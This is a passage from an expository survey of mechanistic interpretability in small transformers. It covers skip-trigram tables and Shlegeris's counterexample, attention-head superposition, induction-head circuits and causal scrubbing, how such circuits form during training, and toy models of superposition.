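Splitting a head into two tables limits what it can express. Elhage and colleagues compare a head to a function of the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c),$$

where $a$ is the source token, $b$ the current token and $c$ the next token. The first factor corresponds to attention and the second to the OV table. No factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together.

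Their example uses the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose a single head handles both. It has to attend to "keep" when the current token is "in", and also when it is "at". Its OV table has to raise "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". If the head gives "keep" half of its attention in both cases, and the OV entries for "mind" and "bay" are both 4, the logits change as follows:

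| Current token, with "keep" earlier | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | +2 | +2 |
| "at" | +2 | +2 |

The head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by about 7. Changing the attention does not solve the problem. If "at" gave "keep" only a quarter of its attention, both numbers in the second row would fall to 1 but still be equal.

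The full model may still seldom write "in bay", because the direct path can give "bay" a very low logit after "in", and other heads can help. Elhage and colleagues found unwanted combinations very often in the tables, but thought the benefit of the useful ones probably outweighed the harm. They did not measure how much the unwanted combinations raised the loss, or check whether the problem continues in larger models. Even so, this is an early example of an error that would look baffling from the model's outputs alone but that an analyst can explain from the weights.

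### Whether anyone fully understands such a model

Elhage and colleagues said they understood one-layer models in the way one understands a large database or a giant linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs. They wrote that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the QK and OV tables of 12 heads have about 60 billion entries in total, even though the model stores each head in fewer than 200,000 weights.

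Individual entries can also be misleading. When tokens tend to appear together, an effect can be split among their entries in many ways, as it can among correlated variables in a regression. A head may have an entry of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already handles it. Elhage and colleagues hoped for a way to break up the matrices that would give a shorter description, but they did not have one.

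The tables work only where a head's inputs are token embeddings, as in the first layer. A later method extends the idea by splitting the query and key into learned features instead of tokens. It was published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. The method multiplies out the same bilinear form, which makes the attention score a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, plus terms for a bias and for whatever the features miss. In one example from the Thread, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, a relationship that an analyst could not have found in a table of tokens.

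### Shlegeris's counterexample

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the claim that a one-layer model is an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read directly from the weights. He and some other readers had taken this as a mathematical statement, which he argued was false. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so if it attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. Earlier tokens can therefore affect one another's influence, which would not happen if each skip-trigram added a fixed amount.

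His example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict the last. If the string starts with A, the last letter is T after C and F after D, and if it starts with B, these are reversed. Knowing only one of the first two letters leaves the chance of T at 50%.

No sum of skip-trigrams can solve this. Let $s(X)$ be the amount by which an earlier letter $X$ raises the logit of T compared with that of F when the current letter is Q, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q itself. Getting all four strings right requires

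$$q+s(A)+s(C) > 0, \qquad q+s(B)+s(D) > 0,$$
$$q+s(A)+s(D) < 0, \qquad q+s(B)+s(C) < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives a positive total, while adding the two in the second line gives a negative total. Both totals contain the same terms, so the four conditions cannot all hold.

A transformer with one layer and two heads can solve it. Shlegeris chose the following attention scores for the current letter Q, along with what each head adds to the logits when it attends to a letter:

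| Letter | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On the input ACQ, C has the highest score in head 1, so nearly all of that head's attention goes to C and it raises T. In head 2, A has the highest score, so the head attends to A and adds nothing, and the model predicts T. On BCQ, head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and raises F. D works the same way with the answers reversed. Head 1 therefore affects the prediction only for strings that begin with A, and head 2 only for strings that begin with B.

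Freezing the attention weights does not answer the objection. It makes the logits linear for one text at a time, but the important part of the computation in this example is computing the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that a head's attention depends on all the tokens it could attend to, but did not develop the point.

Shlegeris also disputed the claim about understanding. In his view, someone understands a parameter only if they can say what it does without knowing the other parameters or the data. In head 1, C has a score of 0, and the head attends to C if the text begins with A but ignores it if the text begins with B. He imagined a similar head in a language model that suggests related nouns in news articles but switches off in computer code by attending strongly to Python keywords. Someone who read its skip-trigrams one by one would never notice the switch.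 He reported that participants in a Redwood research programme had tested how well skip-trigrams describe real one-layer language models, and he summed up the fit they found as fairly good but not excellent.

### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, accepted the example and said he had not realised that competition for attention could produce this behaviour. He still thought skip-trigrams were a good way to describe one-layer models, if one remembers that they compete. He compared them to proteins, which bind to other molecules with different strengths. A protein that binds strongly can block a weaker one, but each still has its own binding strength. He added that "independent" in the original paper referred to the heads, whose outputs add up, and not to the skip-trigrams within a head.

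Shlegeris proved that one-layer transformers can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, so a list of large entries is not a complete description. Olah's reply defends a more modest claim, which also holds. The two tables for each head, the direct path, the position vectors and the softmax rule determine the output for every input, so the weights contain the whole algorithm. But an analyst cannot know one entry's effect without comparing it to the scores of the other tokens present. Shlegeris and Olah also disagreed about how far an explanation should depend on the data a model usually sees, a question that comes up again with circuits in pretrained models.

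A trained model provides some evidence that the competition occurs outside constructed examples. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny one-layer models on sequences of two different names followed by a repeat of one. The models had to output the name that appeared only once. With one head, the model split its probability about evenly between the two names. With two heads, it solved all 60 sequences.

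Adhikari presented this as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument, because skip-trigrams cannot solve the task, though this is true only if they ignore position. A fixed rule that makes the names in the first two places more likely and the name in the third place less likely would always give the right answer, and two heads could carry it out without the names competing for attention. On average, the trained model's second head instead attended to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. In a single layer, the third name can change the attention on the first two only by competing with them. The model therefore used the effect Shlegeris described, although the task did not require it.

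### An algorithm mistaken for superposition

A related dispute began with skip-trigrams like the "keep" phrases. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed that attention heads might show something like superposition, in which a model stores more attention patterns than it has heads by spreading each pattern over several heads. They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared unusually often. These skip-trigrams shared a source token but needed different outputs for different current tokens, as in "0 … 1 4" and "0 … 2 5". They called these skip-trigrams "OV-incoherent" because the OV table does not depend on the current token.

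One head cannot store two such skip-trigrams without errors. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition. They warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

At that point they did not know what algorithm the models had learned. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads are enough to handle a large number of these skip-trigrams with no loss. The first head always attends to the current token and predicts its partner, so 1 leads to 4 and 2 leads to 5, whether or not 0 has appeared. The second head attends to 0 if it appeared earlier, and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added, so the model predicts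 the partner only when 0 came earlier.

The same method would fix the "keep" problem. One head would predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", and the other would cancel both predictions unless "keep" had appeared. The method also shows how misleading a direct reading of the tables can be. Whether the model makes a prediction at all depends on 0, but the OV entries for 0 are all zero in this solution, so an analyst who searched for large entries would conclude that 0 has no effect on the output.

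The researchers added that the skip-trigrams are split less neatly in trained models, with each head handling some of them. But they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. The models had needed fewer heads than the researchers had assumed, and a computation spread over two heads had been mistaken for overcrowding.

Other researchers later studied attention-head superposition in different toy models. *Gated Attention Blocks* tested a modified attention layer on the same kind of data and assigned each skip-trigram to a single head. This shows that skip-trigrams can be separated by head, but not that the original model had too few heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* used a different task, in which the current token stays the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each of the model's two heads ranked the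 possible tokens and attended to the highest-ranked one present. The rankings ran in opposite directions, so together the heads covered both tokens. Each head raised the score of every answer compatible with the token it attended to, and only the correct answer was raised by both. However, a single head with at least four dimensions could also solve the task. One of the authors later wrote that they were much less impressed by the work in retrospect, though they still found some of the behaviour interesting.

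A later experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread avoided part of this problem by fixing the correct answer in advance. The researchers generated random output weights and sparse attention patterns for five heads, combined the results, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce them. The trained model arranged the five patterns in a geometry much like the one seen when neurons share features. A hidden shortcut is less likely because the weights of the five heads are random. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a toy model of this kind was part of the reason Anthropic's interpretability team had prioritized attention superposition. They asked readers to treat their own results as preliminary.

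## Two attention layers: composition and the induction head

A second attention layer makes a real difference only if its heads use the output of first-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. Without composition, they point out, a two-layer model is just a one-layer model with more heads, and it gains only more skip-trigrams. In the small two-layer models they studied, composition seemed to serve mainly to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that had followed it.

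### Three kinds of composition

After the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the first-layer heads. A second-layer head reads this sum three times, to compute its queries, keys and values. A first-layer head $h_1$ can therefore influence a second-layer head $h_2$ in three ways:

| Kind | Product of weights | What $h_1$ changes |
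|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^T\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what $h_2$ matches against, at the current position |
| Key composition | $W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what an earlier position offers for matching |
| Value composition | $W_{OV}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what $h_2$ moves from the position it attends to |

Query and key composition affect where a head attends. In a one-layer model, the attention score $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ depends only on the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ and on the positions themselves. In the second layer, both vectors also contain information about other tokens, so the score can depend on the neighbours of either token.

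Value composition affects only what a head moves. If $h_1$ moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and $h_2$ moves it from $j$ to $i$, the effect is the same as moving it directly from $k$ to $i$. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Two heads that each attend one token back would together act like a head that attends two tokens back. A two-layer model with 12 heads in each layer has 24 heads but 144 possible virtual heads, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

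### Why one layer is not enough

Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A", and the model should predict "B". In a one-layer model, the key at the position of B depends only on B and its position, so it would be the same if the text contained "C B" instead. The head therefore has no direct way to attend more to a B because it followed an A. It could attend to the earlier A, but that would give it information only about A, not about the token that came next.

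Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They define the task as outputting, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. The proof imagines a text of the form

$$e_1\, f_1\; e_2\, f_2\; \dots\; e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

in which each $f$ is a bit, 0 or 1, and each $e$ is 0 except for one, which is a question mark. The right answer at the end is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows where the question mark is. In a one-layer model, Alice can work out what the bits contribute to each head without knowing where the question mark is, because the keys at those positions don't depend on their neighbours. She can therefore send Bob a short summary for each head (a weighted average and a total weight), and Bob can compute the model's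 answer. But Bob might need any of the $k$ bits, so no message shorter than $k$ bits can always work. It follows that the number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem describes how size must grow, so it does not rule out that a large one-layer model could do the task on texts of ordinary length. For a model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, the product of the three numbers is about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens that Elhage and colleagues' models could process at once. The evidence that one-layer models of practical size don't learn the task comes from training them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models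 with at least two layers, and later researchers saw one-layer models fail on synthetic versions of the task.

### How the circuit works

The two-layer solution makes each key depend on the token before it. It has three steps:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes information about that token into the residual stream at the current position. Each position now carries a record of its predecessor.
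2. An induction head in the second layer computes its query from the current token and its keys from these records. The score is high wherever an earlier token's predecessor matches the current token.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises that token's logit.

Step 2 is a case of key composition. It adds to the attention score the term

$$t_i^T\,\big(W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E\big)\, t_{j-1},$$

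where $h_1$ is the previous-token head and $h_2$ the induction head. The matrix in brackets is another table with a row and a column for every token. It should have large values where the two tokens are the same.

The sequence A B C A illustrates the calculation. The numbers are invented and do not come from a trained model. Suppose the score is 5 where the predecessor matches the current token and 0 elsewhere:

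| Position | Token | Record of its predecessor | Score for the last A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on B is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98. If the OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of any token that receives full attention, B's logit rises by about 3.9, and the logits of A and C barely rise. B's odds against a token that the head does not affect become about 50 times higher.

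A score of 5 would be too low in a longer text, because every non-matching position gets a small share of the attention. With 2,048 positions and one match, the attention on B would fall to about 0.07, and restoring it to 0.98 would require a score of about 11.5.

When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and do almost nothing, because the value vector there is small. In their attention diagrams, the researchers therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector to show how much information a head moves.

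*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that the circuit needs only one head per layer and no MLPs. Only the first layer has to use position, and only the second has to compare tokens. Elhage and colleagues note that models that store position vectors in the residual stream can produce the same behaviour with a different algorithm. Seeing a model continue a repeated sequence therefore does not show which circuit it uses.

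Unlike the copying heads in one-layer models, an induction head can use a pairing that never occurred in training, as long as it occurred earlier in the text.

### The tests in 2021

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern when they ran a two-layer model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where names such as "Dursley" recur and are split into several tokens. One well-known paragraph was weak evidence, so they also tested the model on sequences of random tokens, each repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one.

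This test shows only what the heads do. To check how they do it, the researchers took the eigenvalue score they had used to detect copying and applied it to two matrices for each head. The OV table should have positive eigenvalues if the head copies, and the key-composition table given above should have them if the head matches identical tokens. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this check was circular, since they had chosen the heads partly for their strong key composition. They answered that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, and that nothing in the selection favoured copying.

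They also checked whether the model relied on virtual heads. Ablating a virtual head is awkward because it is a product of two real heads and has no activation of its own to set to zero. Their solution was to run the model several times:

1. The first run records every attention pattern.
2. The second run imposes these patterns and sets every head's output to zero, but saves what each head would have written. Its loss reflects the direct path from embedding to output.
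3. The third run imposes the patterns again and has each head write what it saved in the second run. No head has received another head's output, so its loss reflects only the direct path and single heads.

The contribution of value composition is the difference in loss between the third run and the full model. This difference was small, and most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer. Every run used the same recorded attention patterns, so the result does not measure the contribution of query or key composition, which act by changing those patterns.

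### The correction

The researchers had found the heads to examine by measuring how strongly each first-layer head composed with each second-layer head. For key composition, the measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

minus the value expected for random matrices. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The resulting diagram showed only one significant kind of composition, key composition between a single previous-token head and several induction heads.

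Olah later reported a bug in a software library the team had written for these calculations. To save time, the library changed the order of the matrices in a product, which leaves nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the Frobenius norm. As a result, the calculation accidentally measured how far an induction head's query used the same subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. The induction mechanism requires exactly this overlap, so the induction circuit stood out while most other composition did not show up.

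The corrected diagram still shows strong key composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram, not the tests on random tokens and eigenvalues. But the model was more complicated than the researchers believed when they chose it as a simple case. Their original text mentioned that other models had heads that attended further back, presumably so that an induction head could match more than one preceding token.

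### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research tested the idealised mechanism more strictly, in a different two-layer model. Its method, causal scrubbing, starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter, then replaces the information reaching the supposedly irrelevant parts with information from another text, chosen at random. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should stay about as good. If they get worse, the model was using something the hypothesis left out.

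The model had no MLPs and eight heads in each layer. The researchers picked out two induction heads from their attention patterns on a short text written to invite induction, and one previous-token head from its pattern on ordinary web text. They measured the loss only where the current token was one for which a simple induction rule predicts better, on average, than word-pair frequencies. The model's loss on these cases was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran entirely on the other text. The researchers then scored each hypothesis by how much of this difference it recovered:

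$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160},$$

where $L$ is the loss after scrubbing. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it is not strictly a fraction.

The naive hypothesis was the mechanism described above, with queries and values that depend only on the token at their own position and keys that depend only on the previous-token head. It recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined it step by step:

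| What may carry information to the induction heads | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the other first-layer heads, but not the way their attention varies with the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves the previous-token head and three other heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
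| 4. Starts from refinement 2 and, for queries, treats those three heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads' weights had apparently adapted to this change, which scrubbing removed. The second refinement allows a head to match on more than one token. In the researchers' example, the name "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone.

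The three heads in the third refinement attend to all copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them also attended to every earlier "Democratic". Averaging the head's attention over many texts had hidden this. Since a first-layer head receives only token embeddings as input, attending to another copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. The third refinement recovered 91% by leaving whole heads alone, so it explained less about them. The fourth specifies what the three heads do and still recovered 86%.

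The last refinement covers exceptions in the previous-token head's behaviour. In "I've", the tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and when the current token is a full stop or "to". The researchers used rules like these to class every position as typical or atypical. When they scrubbed the head's attention, they replaced it only with attention from a position of the same class. They called the rules clearly somewhat wrong, but using them still improved the score.

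### What is left of the idealised mechanism

Buck Shlegeris thought it was healthy to work through the idealised algorithm, but he concluded from these experiments that it described little of what the heads were doing, and that many readers believed a stronger claim than the evidence supported. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 paper and recommended it to newcomers, accepted the caveat. He still valued the strict induction head as an example of the kind of algorithm attention can carry out, even if it does not fully match a real model.

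Olah thought the results refined the original account without refuting it. He compared this to believing that a neuron detects golden retrievers and later learning that it detects floppy ears on several breeds. The first description was wrong, but the neuron was still detecting one feature, not doing several unrelated jobs. He pointed out that the 2021 paper had already described matching on longer sequences and had called its one-token version the minimal way to build an induction head. He blamed the library bug for the team's misreading of its own two-layer model. Olah also believed that most induction heads were at least primarily induction heads, based mainly on informal inspection of many random texts. Redwood's side conceded that its scrubbing results did not address that question.

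The results partly support both positions. A score of 35% is too low for the naive mechanism to count as a description of these heads. But scrubbing is a harsh test, because it supplies misleading information where an ablation would supply none, and the score combines errors in the claims about values, keys and queries. The claims about values and keys did fairly well on their own. The claim about queries was the weakest, mostly because it left out first-layer heads that process the current token and a few tokens just before it. The refined account still describes a head that matches recent tokens against earlier text and copies what came next.

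### How the circuit forms

Learning one part of the circuit doesn't help a model much until it has also learned the other. The induction head needs the previous-token head's records to find a match, and those records go unused without an induction head. The loss therefore tends to stay flat for a long time and then fall suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this process in two-layer attention-only models.

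Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them. The answer always came right after the earlier occurrence of the repeated character, which makes this an induction task. At first the models chose between the two labels in the sequence and were right half the time. Later, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%, and the models also succeeded with characters and pairs of labels not seen in training.

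Several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads, although one would have been enough. Removing any single head barely changed the accuracy. Removing the strongest head lowered it by only about one percentage point, to 98%, because the other heads could together replace it. Keeping only the strongest head also gave about 98%. When the researchers trained the model with only one second-layer head switched on, it still learned the task, but more slowly.

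To find out what caused the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation at its correct result from the start of training and watched how the rest developed. They identified three subcircuits:

- the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward,
- the match between queries and keys in the induction head, and
- the copying of the attended label to the output.

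The drop took about 200,000 training steps with nothing clamped and about 75,000 with the first layer clamped. When the researchers clamped any two of the subcircuits they tested together, the remaining one improved much more smoothly. Earlier work had focused on the first two subcircuits and treated copying as easy.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why three smooth processes can produce a sudden change. Suppose success depends on the product of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the loss

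$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc .$$

The second expression is the push that training gives to $a$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each number therefore grows slowly while the others are small, and all three speed up together as they grow.

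The division into subcircuits also explained how the data affected timing. Increasing the number of different characters delayed the drop, and the clamped runs showed that it made only matching harder to learn. Increasing the number of labels also delayed the drop, but it made only copying harder to learn. Singh and colleagues also found nontrivial value composition in their networks, unlike Elhage and colleagues in theirs, so the way heads work together varies even among small attention-only models.

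A later mathematical analysis identified nearly the same three parts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the transformer by giving each head's output its own part of the residual stream. They proved that 19 numbers then describe every change training makes to the weights, whatever the model's size. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the whole data distribution, and that no direction in the data is special. In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the repeated item attend to the right label, and one copies that label to the output. Training only these three, with the other 16 held at zero, produced the circuit slightly faster.

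Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three quantities always emerge in the same order and that, under these assumptions, the time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the context length.

They had begun with a standard two-layer transformer trained on a similar task, with one head in each layer. Its weights were close to the idealised algorithm, with some noise. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it, and the second layer matched identical tokens. Redwood's model, trained on ordinary text, was much less tidy. One likely reason is that many small improvements help on web text, such as special handling of apostrophes, while only induction helps on a task with random labels.

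### Statistical induction heads

Language rarely repeats itself exactly. Many words can follow "the", and a useful rule would estimate their probabilities from everything that has followed "the" so far. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this kind of prediction with Markov chains, sequences where the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. They typically used two or three states and drew new transition probabilities for every training sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

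The best estimate has a simple form. If state $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a successor, and state $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $k$ is the number of states. Suppose there are three states, and state 2 has been followed by state 1 three times and by state 3 once. The estimates for states 1, 2 and 3 are then 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

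A two-layer transformer can come close to this with an induction head that spreads its attention evenly over every token that followed the current state. In the example, it would give 3/4, 0 and 1/4, and the gap shrinks as the counts grow. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. The version in Sanford and colleagues' theorem uses only the most recent occurrence. The trained models approached the best possible loss, and their attention had the expected form, but a one-layer model never reached the solution.

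The models first gave every state the same probability, then predicted each state according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, without regard to order. After a long plateau, they switched quickly to counting pairs. Half of the circuit can produce the intermediate strategy, because a second layer that matches every token equally averages over the sequence, which gives the frequency of each state.

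The evidence suggests that this intermediate strategy slows learning. Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which all states were equally common overall, so counting single states was useless. These models learned to count pairs much faster, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of chain.

The researchers also analysed a simplified model with two trainable parts. At the start of training, the second layer already received a useful signal, while the first layer's signal mostly favoured the current token. The first layer learned to look one position back only after the second layer had begun to match identical states. While learning this, it also came to favour looking back three, five or any other odd number of positions, although only one position back is useful. The full transformers showed the same preference for odd distances, but the evidence that their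 second layer learns first was less clear.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this work assumes unlimited training data and does not test how well a trained model handles a change in the distribution of chains. The chains are also simpler than text because each state depends on only one earlier state. When Edelman and colleagues made each state depend on the two before it, models with three heads per layer learned the task in four stages, but models with a single head never did better than counting pairs.

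*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent an induction head that matches any fixed number of preceding tokens. Earlier constructions with one head per layer needed three layers. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Matching more tokens creates a further problem, because long sequences seldom recur and counts of what follows them are unreliable. In the original task, what follows one context gives no information about what follows any other. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) also considers chains in which contexts with the same ending tend to be followed by similar tokens, as in language. Predicting well in these chains requires combining the few exact matches for a long context with the more numerous matches for its last one or two tokens.

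## Small MLPs: more features than neurons

Attention-only models leave out the MLP layers, which hold most of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this omission a major weakness of their work. A main obstacle to interpreting these layers was that a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

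A neuron can be polysemantic for at least two reasons. One is that the directions representing the features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so an analyst can separate the features completely by rotating the coordinates.

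The other possible reason is superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, and some neurons have to respond to several features. Two mathematical results make this plausible. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Work on compressed sensing shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the original numbers are zero.

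Neither result shows that training produces such an arrangement. To see whether it does, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks for *Toy Models of Superposition* in which they knew every feature in advance and could watch what training did with them.

### The toy model

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. It stands for the activations of an imagined larger network that has a separate neuron for everything. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

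$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it ignores it. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers assign to each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

A network with two dimensions and five features of different importance represented more of the features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU represented only as many features as it had dimensions at every level of sparsity.

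### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why the ReLU and sparsity both matter. With two features and one dimension, $W$ has two entries. Take $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$:

| Input | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
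| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. The sign of $h$ identifies the feature and the size of $h$ gives its value. If both are active, they partly cancel, and the network loses the smaller one altogether.

Without the ReLU, the first input would produce (0.8, −0.8). The second number is interference, an error in one feature caused by the activity of another. The ReLU turns it into zero, so negative interference doesn't affect the output as long as only one feature is active. Because the ReLU removes negative values, the method needs features that are never negative.

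Whether sharing gives a lower loss depends on how often the features are active. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose the two features are independent and equally important. Sharing causes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. The squared error is then 1/3 on average, so the loss is $p^2/3$. The alternative is $W = [1, 0]$, which restores the first feature perfectly and always outputs the average value of the second. Its loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$.

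| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if one feature is ignored | Loss if they share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 100 times better, because an ignored feature causes an error every time it appears, while a shared dimension causes one only when both features appear together.

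### From dedicated to shared dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored both features in opposite directions along that dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and matched a theoretical comparison of the losses. They described the switch as a phase change, like the one between ice and water.

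Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results. Redwood found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found a solution that the original comparison had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be about $1/\sqrt{2}$ each, so the network outputs the average of the two features for both. He also showed that some transitions are gradual, which explained a blurry region in the original diagram.

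Larger models produced more elaborate arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

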